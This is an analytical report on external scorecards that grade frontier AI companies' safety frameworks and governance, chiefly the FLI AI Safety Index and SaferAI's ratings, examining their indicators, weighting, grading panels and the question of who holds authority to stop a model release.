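# Scorecards and trackers of governance at frontier AI developers

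## What these scorecards are and what they try to measure

An AI governance scorecard is a published comparison in which outsiders grade frontier developers on how they manage the dangers of their own models. Frontier developers are firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Many of them have published a safety framework, a policy on how the firm assesses severe risks from its models (such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control) and what it does about them. The graders read these frameworks, often together with other public material, and assign letter grades or percentages. A tracker is a running record of what companies have promised, published or changed, and it may not include scores.

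The three main scorecards are the AI Safety Index, produced by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit; the ratings of safety frameworks by SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on risk management; and AI Lab Watch, built by a single researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman. Related projects include the OpenAI Files, a dossier on one company, and trackers such as the Seoul Tracker and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, produced by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

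### Why outsiders do the grading

There is no common standard for acceptable risk, so each developer sets its own limit and judges whether it has stayed within it. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, then at the research institute Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), objected that companies should not "grade their own homework". They thought governments should eventually do the grading, with help from academics and civil society. Until then, outside grading could expose gaps in the frameworks, give future regulators some practice, and help a public that cannot easily tell a serious policy from "safety washing", where a company makes its framework sound better than it is.

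They also hoped that companies would compete for good grades. That is plausible, but the same incentive can lead companies to make impressive promises they don't intend to keep. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their own ratings for SaferAI carry this risk. Their better argument is that once one company has committed to a measure, its rivals can hardly call that measure impractical.

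The frameworks now have some legal weight, so a company's commitments are no longer only a matter of reputation. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework.

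### Decision authority

Suppose a company has trained a new model, and its safety team finds that the model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen. The team recommends delaying the release by three months. The chief executive hears the team out but releases the model the following week. The board of directors could overrule him, but it doesn't meet for another month, and all its information about the model comes from him.

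Decision authority is the power to approve, delay or stop the training or release of a model. In this company the chief executive has it. He also has an override, the power to set aside someone else's safety recommendation. The safety team can only advise. The board has formal authority, because the company's rules put it above the chief executive, but it has very little effective authority, because it learns of the decision too late to change it.

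Companies make what are usually called go/no-go decisions about whether to train a model further, let their own staff use it, or release it to the public. A rule about release alone leaves the first two open. An outsider would want to know who makes each decision, whether the safety team's advice is binding, and whether the board learns of an overruled recommendation in time to act. Companies do not make this easy to find out. Stelling and colleagues reviewed frameworks and found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack "clear decision authority".

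### What the evidence can show

Safety frameworks are the obvious place to start. A good one names the body that makes recommendations, the person who decides and the conditions for an override. It cannot show that anyone followed the procedure, and some of its wording may not be binding. A company that says it "may consider" a pause has not committed to pausing, or even to considering it.

Charters, bylaws and similar legal documents cover the top of the chain of authority. A reader can learn from them who appoints and removes directors, whose interests the directors must serve, and therefore whether the board could legally overrule the chief executive. They rarely address particular models.

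Model reports, which companies call model cards or system cards, describe the tests that a developer ran on a model and the results. They are good evidence that the safety team did its work, but they give a biased picture of release decisions. Companies normally write them for models they have decided to release, so a model that the safety team stopped will often have no report.

A survey can gather information that companies have not published. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent nine companies 35 questions on whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety practices, and five replied. The answers are self-reported, and FLI acknowledges as a significant limitation that it cannot independently verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

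The remaining sources, journalism and court papers, are the most likely to reveal effective authority. A reporter may learn that a safety team asked for a delay and did not get one, and a lawsuit may bring out sworn testimony or internal messages about the same episode. But reporters depend on people willing to talk, litigants pick the documents that help their case, and both kinds of evidence are concentrated on the companies that attract the most attention. A firm with no embarrassing record may be well run or may just not have been investigated or sued.

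### From document to grade

Every scorecard involves the same steps, whether or not its makers list them. They choose companies and then indicators, which are the individual questions they use to judge each company. They gather evidence and code it, which means turning a passage into a value on a fixed scale, such as yes or no, a letter or a percentage. They need a rule for silence, meaning a lack of public evidence on an indicator. Then they weight the indicators, combine the results and publish.

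A scorecard's results depend partly on which companies it includes. Stelling and colleagues assess the twelve firms that published a framework after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where companies had promised to write one. SaferAI's table therefore omits six firms, including Mistral, that made the promise but had not kept it, so the lowest-ranked firm in the table is not the lowest in the industry. FLI chooses companies mainly by the strength of their models, so it grades Mistral as well as Chinese developers that have no published framework.

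Scorecards sometimes share indicators. FLI's section on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, but FLI's own panel assigns the grades. When both find a framework weak, their agreement therefore counts for less than it would if each had chosen its indicators and gathered its evidence independently.

How a scorecard treats a company's silence on an indicator can change the score more than any judgment about quality. Suppose an invented company is scored on three indicators. The first, with half the weight, is whether the framework names the person who makes the go/no-go decision, and the coder gives it 50%. The second, with 30% of the weight, is whether the safety team can appeal to the board, and the company has published nothing about it. The third, with the remaining 20%, is whether an outside auditor checks the procedure, and the coder gives it 75%.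 If silence counts as zero, the total is 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 75 = 40%. If silence counts as unknown, the coder leaves out the second indicator and divides by the remaining weight, which gives 40 / 0.7, or about 57%.

SaferAI gives a framework 0% on any indicator it doesn't mention. Stelling and colleagues defend this by saying that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly, so an omission is itself a fault. That seems fair for a question such as who makes decisions, but a zero could mean either that a company has no procedure or that it has one and keeps it private. FLI acknowledges that it also has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. It partly addresses this by avoiding subjects on which companies disclose almost nothing, such as their spending on the security of model weights (the files that make up a trained model).

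Combining weighted scores into one grade obscures whatever the coders found about decision authority. SaferAI sets its weights in advance, with risk governance making up a quarter of the total. FLI lets each reviewer decide how much each indicator matters within its domain, then averages across reviewers and across domains. Of FLI's 37 indicators in 2026, the two closest to decision authority cover company structure and risk governance. Either organisation's overall grade is therefore a poor guide to who can stop a release, and the governance indicators are more useful for that question. How fully readers can check those indicators depends on the organisation. SaferAI publishes its reasoning for each company on each criterion. FLI publishes the evidence it gave its reviewers, which it calls grading sheets, but keeps their individual grades confidential.

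### Text, conduct and legal structure

Two scorecards can code the same company correctly and still disagree, because they may be coding different things. In the earlier example of the firm with the pathogen model, someone who codes the firm's framework finds a clear statement that the chief executive decides after hearing the safety team, and gives good marks for clarity. Someone who codes conduct finds that last month the chief executive overruled a recommendation within a week. A lawyer who codes legal structure notes that the board may dismiss the chief executive, and gives credit for that check even though nobody used it.

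SaferAI now rates companies only on the text of their frameworks. Its first ratings also used model cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues explain that these were dropped because a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a model card may record something the company did once. For instance, Anthropic described an open-ended form of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) in 2022. If the company's current framework doesn't mention the practice, an outsider cannot tell whether it continued. Larger firms also publish more, so including these sources would favor them.

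A score based only on a company's published text can overstate or understate what the company does. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework contained a commitment to share evaluation results. Scoring the text alone can also change the rankings. Stelling and colleagues place Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while FLI and AI Lab Watch place Google DeepMind ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains the more explicit commitments, whereas the other scorecards also credit things like safety research. FLI scores all three objects. Its risk assessment domain covers tests that companies have carried out, its framework domain covers text, and its indicator on company structure covers whether a firm's legal set-up contains enforceable commitments to put safety before profit.

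### From the first ratings to the editions of 2026

Outsiders began grading companies' safety policies around the time of the first AI Safety Summit. On 27 October 2023, the UK government published 42 recommended practices, and six companies released their safety policies the same day at its request. Within days, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, including Stein-Perlman, later of AI Lab Watch, had scored each company on each practice in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. At the time, only Anthropic had published a framework of the kind SaferAI now rates. OpenAI published one in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the month of the Seoul promises. In August 2024, METR described what the existing policies had in common without ranking them.

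The GovAI rubric followed in September 2024, as a proposal for how to grade and not a set of grades; its sample table concerns five made-up frameworks. Alaga and colleagues ask three things of a framework. Would it keep risk acceptable if the company adhered to it? Will the company adhere to it? Can third parties get assurance on both points? They split these into seven criteria, each with a grade from A to F:

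| Question | Criteria | Number of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility, robustness | 7 |
| Adherence | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment | 9 |
| Assurance | Transparency, external scrutiny | 5 |

An A means that any further improvement would be marginal and that the effort clearly matches the stakes, while an F means that almost every part needs work. Three indicators under adherence relate to decision authority. Ownership is whether it is clear who is responsible for implementing the framework. Oversight should ideally be done by people other than those who implement it, and autonomy includes protection from interference by, for example, the product team. These indicators are useful for describing the safety team in the invented company, but none of the 21 indicators directly covers who takes the final decision or whether a board can reverse it.

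Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric. Independent experts, preferably more than twenty, could fill in a survey. In a Delphi study, experts would grade, read one another's anonymised reasons, discuss them in a workshop and then revise their grades, though the grades might drift toward those of the most eminent participants. Auditors could investigate most deeply because they would see confidential papers and interview staff, but only if the company cooperates. That access is almost essential for assessing effective authority, and scorecards built on public evidence lack it.

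The rubric has no weights, which Alaga and colleagues count among its limits. They point out that a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would not deserve praise, and a plain average would hide that. They advise against a single overall grade but suggest that anyone who wants one could multiply the three category scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, a framework with 0.1 for effectiveness and 0.9 for the other two categories averages 0.63, ahead of one with 0.6 in all three. Multiplying reverses the order, giving the first framework 0.08 and the second 0.22. Their formula also puts a weight in front of each category, but in a product these weights merge into one constant and cannot change any ranking. Making one category count for more would require exponents.

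SaferAI began rating companies in October 2024. *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, its own account of that first system, describes a scale up to 5 on which every company fell far short of the "strong" band above 4. By July 2025 SaferAI had moved to 65 criteria and percentage scores, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the second edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) that same month and a third, covering eight companies, in December 2025. The University of California, Berkeley produced a separate risk-management assessment in April 2026, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. FLI released its fourth edition, covering nine companies and evidence up to 3 June, in July 2026.

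FLI and SaferAI still maintain their scorecards. FLI publishes twice a year, and its July 2026 edition dates SaferAI's latest update to July 2026 and AI Lab Watch's to 15 September 2025. AI Lab Watch's scores therefore predate the framework that Anthropic adopted in February 2026. The 2023 review was done only once, and the companies have since replaced the policies it covered.

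## The FLI AI Safety Index: evidence sheets graded by a panel

For the AI Safety Index, staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) collect evidence on each company and sort it into grading sheets. A panel of outside experts reads the sheets and gives letter grades. The most recent edition, Summer 2026, came out in July 2026. Its highest overall grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic.

### How a company gets its grade

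FLI first picks the companies. For this edition it looked for firms that ranked near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, on 11 April 2026 and were still investing in new models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It chose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the United States; Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China; and France's Mistral, which is new to the Index. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but FLI kept it for one more edition.

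FLI then sets 37 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment (6), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4) and Information Sharing (10). It carried 35 over from the previous edition. The two new ones, both in Current Harms, cover how a company handles serious incidents and how it governs military use of its models.

The grading sheet has an entry on every company for each indicator. FLI prefers the companies' own documents and uses journalism for things they have not disclosed. It lists the relevant law next to the evidence, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice, and tells reviewers to treat this as context, not as grading criteria. It also summarises Chinese regulation for each domain. Chinese developers make few voluntary safety promises, which a reviewer used to American firms might mistake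 for indifference, but FLI thinks this may partly be because companies in China look to official rules and drafts for guidance.

Seven reviewers received the sheets on 3 June, the day evidence collection closed. Each graded only the domains in their own field, giving each company one letter per domain for all the indicators together. FLI then converted the letters to numbers and averaged them across reviewers and domains.

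Suppose three reviewers grade an invented company on governance and give it a B-, a C+ and a D. On FLI's scale these are worth 2.7, 2.3 and 1.0, which average 2.0, a C. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so readers see only the C and cannot tell whether the reviewers disagreed sharply or all gave the company a C.

The reviewers may add short justifications, and FLI quotes some of these anonymously. FLI describes no stage at which reviewers compare and revise their grades, as they would in the Delphi study that the GovAI researchers had proposed for their rubric. The main protection against reviewers grading inconsistently is therefore a written scale for each domain, which defines what each grade from A to F requires. FLI calls these standards absolute, meaning that a company doesn't earn a good grade just by being better than its rivals.

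Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so an indicator can count for much more in a domain with few indicators than in one with many. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four on governance would carry about 4% of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing less than 2%. These figures are only illustrative, because FLI sets no weights within domains, and nobody outside the panel can know the actual weights.

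### Letters, numbers and the change since December

The table gives the overall scores from the last two editions and the July 2026 grades in the two domains most relevant to who controls a release. The last column lists the main company framework available to the reviewers.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Governance and Accountability | Safety Frameworks | Framework graded in July 2026 |
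|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | B | B- | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, April 2026 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | C | C+ | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | C- | C | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- | None published |
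| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | D- | D- | None published |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | F | D | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | F | F | None published |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | F | F | None published |

FLI converts scores to letter grades by rounding down. A B- starts at 2.7, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C. FLI's results table correctly lists OpenAI's grade as a C, but the text directly above the table has a C+. That may be left over from December, when OpenAI scored 2.31 and did earn a C+. If FLI had rounded to the nearest letter instead, Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI a C+ and xAI a D-.

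The letter grades therefore make some very small differences look important. FLI's table marks OpenAI with a downward arrow for falling from C+ to C, a loss of 0.03. A single reviewer could cause a drop of about that size by lowering OpenAI's grade in one domain by a full letter. That would cut its overall score by 1/42, or about 0.02, if all seven reviewers graded the domain, and by 1/30, or about 0.03, if only five did.

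The panel has also changed. The Future of Life Institute had eight reviewers in December and now has seven. One of the seven, Robert Trager of Oxford University, is new, so two of the earlier eight must have left. Neither the change of reviewers nor one reviewer changing their mind is likely to explain why xAI's and DeepSeek's scores fell by more than 0.5. xAI's grades dropped in four of the six domains, including from D to F in governance.

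Comparisons with the first two editions are harder. In the first edition, from November 2024, seven experts graded only six companies. FLI has kept the indicators largely stable between editions so that readers can follow a company over time. Readers can use them to track large changes in its score or new facts in the grading sheets, but not changes of a few hundredths of a point.

Even a rise to a new letter grade can hide a weakened commitment. Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ in December to B- in July. Between those grades, the company replaced its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models with a weaker one that depends on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on the weakened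 commitments at several companies.

The higher grade is arguably justified. Reviewers considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed, and it now provides for an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company followed its own procedures. The average score may also have risen very little, since a move from 2.69 to 2.70 turns a C+ into a B-. But a single letter grade cannot show that a framework became both more thorough and less binding.

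### What the governance grade covers

Under FLI's scale for Governance and Accountability, an A requires clear and enforceable accountability at every level, with strong whistleblowing, legal and oversight systems. A B allows minor gaps in enforcement or transparency. A company gets a C if it has basic mechanisms but they are unclear or inconsistently applied, and a D if roles are vague and there are few channels for reporting. An F means there is no credible framework, or governance exists only in name.

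Three of the four indicators are about whistleblowing and only one concerns the company's legal structure, although a reader might expect such a scale to be about who makes decisions. FLI's method chapter also introduces the domain with a sentence about openness and public messaging that belongs to Information Sharing, but the reviewers had the correct description in their sheets.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have binding provisions in their legal structures. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. An independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. OpenAI's for-profit company is also a public benefit corporation, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. xAI, by contrast, gave up its benefit corporation status in May 2024 but continued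 to claim it in court. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026.

For each of the other six firms, FLI writes only "For-profit company", adding that Google DeepMind is part of Google. This is accurate, but a reviewer cannot learn from it who appoints the directors or holds the votes at Meta, for example. The indicator is good at identifying companies with unusual structures but much less useful for finding out who has power in an ordinary one.

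The whistleblowing indicators cover how much of its whistleblowing policy a company publishes, how good that policy is, and how the company has treated employees who spoke up. These bear on decision authority only indirectly. In the earlier example, where a chief executive releases a dangerous model against the safety team's advice, a good whistleblowing policy would let someone on the team tell the board without losing their job, but it would not give the team power to stop the release.

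FLI does record who makes that decision, but in the Safety Frameworks domain. One of that domain's four indicators is Risk Governance, and its sheet has six entries, on decision-making, advice, audit, oversight, culture and transparency. A reviewer would read there, for instance, that xAI's framework doesn't name anyone responsible for deployment decisions. If every entry, indicator and domain had equal weight, the entry on decision-making would account for 1/144 of the overall score (1/6 × 1/4 × 1/6), or about 0.7%.

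The reviewers' written comments are more useful here than their grades, because a C+ or a C doesn't show which problems the reviewers found. They complained that OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisers and that Google DeepMind lacks clear decision-making authority, and FLI turned both complaints into recommendations.

Much of the evidence on how companies treat employees who speak up does not concern AI safety. FLI's entry on Google includes a sales employee's claim that the company retaliated after she reported her manager's sexual misconduct, a claim a judge later dismissed. According to the OpenAI entry, in January 2026 the company fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, and gave sexual discrimination as the reason. Employers dispute some of these cases, and others are hard to interpret. How a firm treats harassment complaints is probably some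 guide to how it would treat a complaint about a dangerous model, but only a loose one.

FLI says good evidence would be an anonymous staff survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, along with no credible retaliation case in the past 24 months. It mentions no such survey in its entries on the nine companies, so the panel has to judge the culture of firms with thousands of employees largely from lawsuits and news stories.

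### The whistleblowing score

FLI, rather than the panel, produces the most detailed score in the governance sheet. It scores each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 items, from 0 to 10, and gives the result to the reviewers as evidence. It took most of the items from international reference standards, such as the EU's whistleblowing directive, and added some that are specific to AI. Where it finds no information, it gives 0.

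FLI sorts the items into five categories, takes the mean score in each category, and then takes the mean of those five scores. The table reconstructs this calculation for the three highest-scoring companies from the item scores FLI printed.

| Category | Items | Weight of one item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels | 8 | 2.5% | 8.25 | 8.38 | 6.38 |
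| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 2.9% | 7.00 | 7.43 | 7.86 |
| Investigations | 5 | 4% | 3.00 | 5.60 | 5.00 |
| System governance and quality checks | 5 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI-specific provisions | 4 | 5% | 10.00 | 5.50 | 10.00 |
| **Mean of the five categories** | | | **5.65** | **5.38** | **5.85** |
| Total printed by FLI | | | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Mean of all 29 items | | | 5.86 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

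Anthropic's total is based on a policy dated March 2026, and OpenAI's on one dated January 2026. OpenAI has the higher mean in three of the five categories. It gets full marks for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days and for promising feedback within three months, while Anthropic gets 0 for both. Anthropic has the higher total because of the AI-specific category, where OpenAI gets 0 for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies and only 2 for protecting employees who report that the company has deceived evaluators, regulators or the public.

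The AI-specific category has four items and the category on reporting channels has eight, so each AI-specific item counts twice as much as each item on reporting channels. This weighting is a by-product of how many items FLI put in each category, though one can defend it in an index of AI safety. If all 29 items counted equally, Anthropic would have 170 of 290 possible points and OpenAI 169.

In Google's row, FLI printed a 10 for each of the four AI-specific items but a 9 for the category, which is impossible if the category score is their mean. With a 9, Google's total comes to about 5.65, close enough to the printed 5.6. With the 10 that the items imply, it comes to 5.85. So either one of the four item scores is too high, or FLI's total is too low and Google should rank first instead of second.

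Two other rows have totals that don't match their item scores. xAI's items give 1.2, but FLI printed 1.0, and Mistral's give 0.1, but FLI printed 0.5. Perhaps someone revised the item scores without updating the totals. The totals for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba Cloud do match their items, so the method is not in doubt. Readers can find these mismatches only because FLI published the item scores along with the totals.

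At least one item score is also open to question. FLI gives Anthropic 0 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but its own sheet on Safety Frameworks records that complaints about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the company's safety framework, go to at least one board member. This covers only one executive but seems to deserve some credit. Full marks would raise Anthropic's total to 5.90, just above Google's corrected 5.85, so the order of the top three is too fragile to mean much.

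The rule that missing information scores 0 affects the totals much more than these slips do. In the system governance category, eight of the nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, get 0 on every item, such as whether the company tracks how well its whistleblowing system works and how long it keeps records. Only Meta scores, for its training programme. FLI doesn't mark whether each zero means that the practice is missing or that the information is. If the whole category were treated as unknown and left out, Anthropic's total would rise from 5.65 to 7.06 and OpenAI's from 5.38 to 6.73.

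Publishing a policy also counts twice, because public access is one of the 29 items and FLI has a separate indicator for transparency. Google has no public whistleblowing policy for DeepMind, so it does poorly on both. Most of the credit FLI gives Google on the 29 items is based on Google's answers to FLI's survey, whereas anyone can read Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies.

That may help explain why the panel's grades don't follow the score. FLI printed a higher whistleblowing total for Google than for OpenAI, but the reviewers gave Google a C- for the domain and OpenAI a C. Unlike Google, OpenAI is also controlled by a nonprofit. The conflict between policy and conduct is starker at Meta. Its policy scores 4.7, but the company has been enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir and faces $50,000 for each breach. Meta's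 D+ suggests that the reviewers gave its conduct a lot of weight, as they should have.

### Grading companies that publish nothing

FLI has a fixed rule for handling a company's silence on the 29 items, but the panel has no such rule for its grades, and the reviewers disagreed about companies with little public evidence. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which all got an F. Others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation at these companies. FLI comments that an absence of reports is neither proof of accountability nor a documented failure.

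Alibaba Cloud got a D-, although its record on retaliation is worse than Z.ai's. In 2021 an Alibaba employee accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. The company fired the manager, but later dismissed her too, saying she had spread false information, and it dismissed ten others who had publicised the case internally. FLI found no reported retaliation at Z.ai. But Alibaba, unlike Z.ai, has some kind of written policy. Its code of ethics tells employees to report violations to a compliance officer and forbids retaliation, which earned it 0.5 out of 10. Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions in FLI's survey and scored 0.

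A firm with a thin policy and a documented case of retaliation therefore finished ahead of one with neither. FLI's scale allows this seemingly perverse result because a D is for limited channels and an F is for no credible framework. FLI also tells reviewers to give events of the past 24 months twice the weight of older ones, so the 2021 case does less damage. The whistleblowing score alone cannot explain the difference, since Mistral's printed total is also 0.5 and it got an F.

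The report gives domain results only as letters. An F covers every score below 0.7 and a D- starts at 0.7, so Alibaba's D- and Z.ai's F could be a hundredth of a point apart or more than half a point. Z.ai's overall score of 0.88 is slightly above Alibaba's 0.87, even though none of its domain grades is higher than Alibaba's.

The reviewers were less strict about non-disclosure in the Safety Frameworks domain. On FLI's scale, a company with no credible framework should get an F, and four of the nine companies have published none. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-. All four had signed general commitments on AI safety, which one reviewer dismissed as generic. The reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba some extra credit for having dedicated safety teams. That information is useful, but the domain is supposed to be about published frameworks, and a D- could lead a reader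 to think that Z.ai has a weak framework rather than none.

FLI's summaries of Chinese law give reviewers little help in assessing governance, because FLI says that China has no system for protecting whistleblowers, especially in AI safety. A reviewer could treat that as an excuse for the Chinese firms or as a reason for them to do more on their own. FLI lets each reviewer decide, and because the grades are confidential, nobody can tell which view prevailed.

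### Evidence borrowed from other scorecards

For Safety Frameworks, FLI used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. If the reviewers also saw SaferAI's percentage scores, their grades could partly reflect those scores. FLI's account of the 2026 method mentions SaferAI's indicators and evidence but not its scores, which suggests that the reviewers graded without them, though the scores are public and any reviewer could look them up.

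The same account does not cover what the 2025 panels saw. If they saw the scores, any agreement with SaferAI that year is even weaker evidence.

FLI started with AI Lab Watch's list of the companies' safety research. Stein-Perlman had compiled publications up to July 2025 that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse of AI or from systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. He left out model cards and work on making models more capable. FLI extended the list to 31 May 2026 and added the companies he had not covered.

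The list has 46 items for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind, 28 for OpenAI, 9 for Meta and 4 for Alibaba Cloud. The other four companies have none. The yearly totals are hard to compare. Anthropic has 20 items for 2025 and 8 for 2026, but the 2026 figure covers only five months, so the rate is about the same. FLI also took over the compiling in the middle of 2025, and it may define safety research differently from the previous compiler. The counts don't measure quality, and a company can raise its count by splitting one project into several papers.

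The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to report risks, helped FLI research the companies' policies for the governance domain. Its expertise is useful, but it also has a cause to advance, so people may ask whether its advocacy could bias the research, as they often do about FLI itself.

### The independence of the panel

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns on AI policy. It lists the Index on its home page alongside a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" and a project called "Protect What's Human", and invites visitors to take action. Readers may fairly question whether it can impartially grade the companies it is trying to influence.

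Some of the reviewers are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur is founder and president of Encode, a youth-led group that advocates AI regulation. David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI and founded the organisation Evitable. On the Index's web page, the Future of Life Institute quotes him calling the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". It also quotes Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who accuses companies of planning to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

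The rest of the panel is more varied. Trager directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, Tegan Maharaj and Sharon Li are machine-learning academics, and Yi Zeng directs an AI safety institute in Beijing. FLI says it chose all seven for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Excluding people with conflicts is sensible, but those who know enough to grade these companies usually still have strong opinions.

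Harsh reviewers would distort the companies' grades more than their ranking. If all seven reviewers graded every domain, and two of them marked every company a full letter too low, overall scores would be too low by 2/7 of a point, or about 0.29. The effect would be smaller near the bottom of the scale, because a reviewer cannot give anything below an F. Correcting for this would raise Anthropic to a B- and OpenAI and Google DeepMind to a C+, but the ranking would hardly change.

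A reviewer who was harsh toward one company in particular could also affect the ranking. Readers can't check for this because the reviewers' grades are confidential. FLI could publish the grades without names, as it already does when it quotes reviewers' comments. This would show how much the reviewers disagreed while still protecting them from pressure.

FLI's influence is a bigger concern than the panel's. FLI chooses the indicators and the reviewers and writes the sheets. One of the ten indicators in Information Sharing is whether a company answered FLI's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by FLI, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with FLI about policy, regardless of its safety practices.

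The sheets also contain opinions. In the entry on Anthropic's strategy for existential safety, FLI writes that the company has "arguably become the leading driver of the superintelligence race". That may be right, but the independent panel is there to reach such conclusions itself. FLI's scores for whistleblowing policies are also judgments, although they look more like measurements when the panel receives them.

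FLI answers part of this concern well by publishing the sheets, so anyone can look up the passage behind an entry and find mistakes such as the one in Google's row. It says it used the same search methods and standards of evidence for every company. If FLI had slanted the evidence badly, the companies could point to the slanted entries. But readers have only the average grades and a selection of anonymous comments to show how the panel got from the evidence to the grades.

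Publishing the sheets does not verify the companies' claims in them. This problem is worst where a company's survey answers are the only source, as they are for much of Google's whistleblowing score. News reports provide a partial check, and they showed Meta acting against the spirit of its own policy. FLI also concedes that it may undervalue safety culture because it concentrates on what it can document, and that grades are less consistent because reviewers choose their own weights.

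## SaferAI's ratings: 65 weighted criteria applied to safety frameworks

SaferAI's own researchers, rather than an outside panel, read each company's safety framework, score it on 65 criteria and publish their reason for every score. Stelling and colleagues set out this method in December 2025 and applied it to twelve frameworks. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median score was 18%.

SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so these figures are not its latest. Several companies have also replaced the frameworks that the paper covers. The paper is still the best guide to how SaferAI scores, because it includes the quotations and reasoning behind each mark.

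### From a passage to a percentage

The twelve companies include the big American developers and less familiar firms such as Cohere of Canada, G42 of Abu Dhabi, Naver of South Korea and Magic, a coding start-up. SaferAI took its criteria from a model of AI risk management that its founder, Siméon Campos, published with colleagues in 2025. The model adapts practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Stelling and colleagues call the result an aspirational benchmark and do not claim that any AI company could reach 100% today.

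The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and how it measures that risk. Risk treatment covers safeguards against theft, misuse and misbehaviour by the model, and whether the company keeps checking that they work. Risk governance covers who makes decisions about risk, who oversees them and what the company tells outsiders.

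Risk analysis is the most technical of these. A company should first state its risk tolerance, the most harm it is willing to risk, for example as a number of deaths from a biological attack. It then needs a key risk indicator as a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a virology test, and a key control indicator as a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of dangerous requests that the model refuses. Each risk threshold is paired with a control threshold that the safeguards must reach once a model passes the risk threshold. If they can't, the framework should commit the company to pausing development or deployment.

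For each criterion, the scorers work through a checklist and then choose one of seven values:

| Score | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the criterion |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement with almost no detail |
| 25% | Sparse, underdeveloped information |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
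| 100% | The highest possible standard in every respect |

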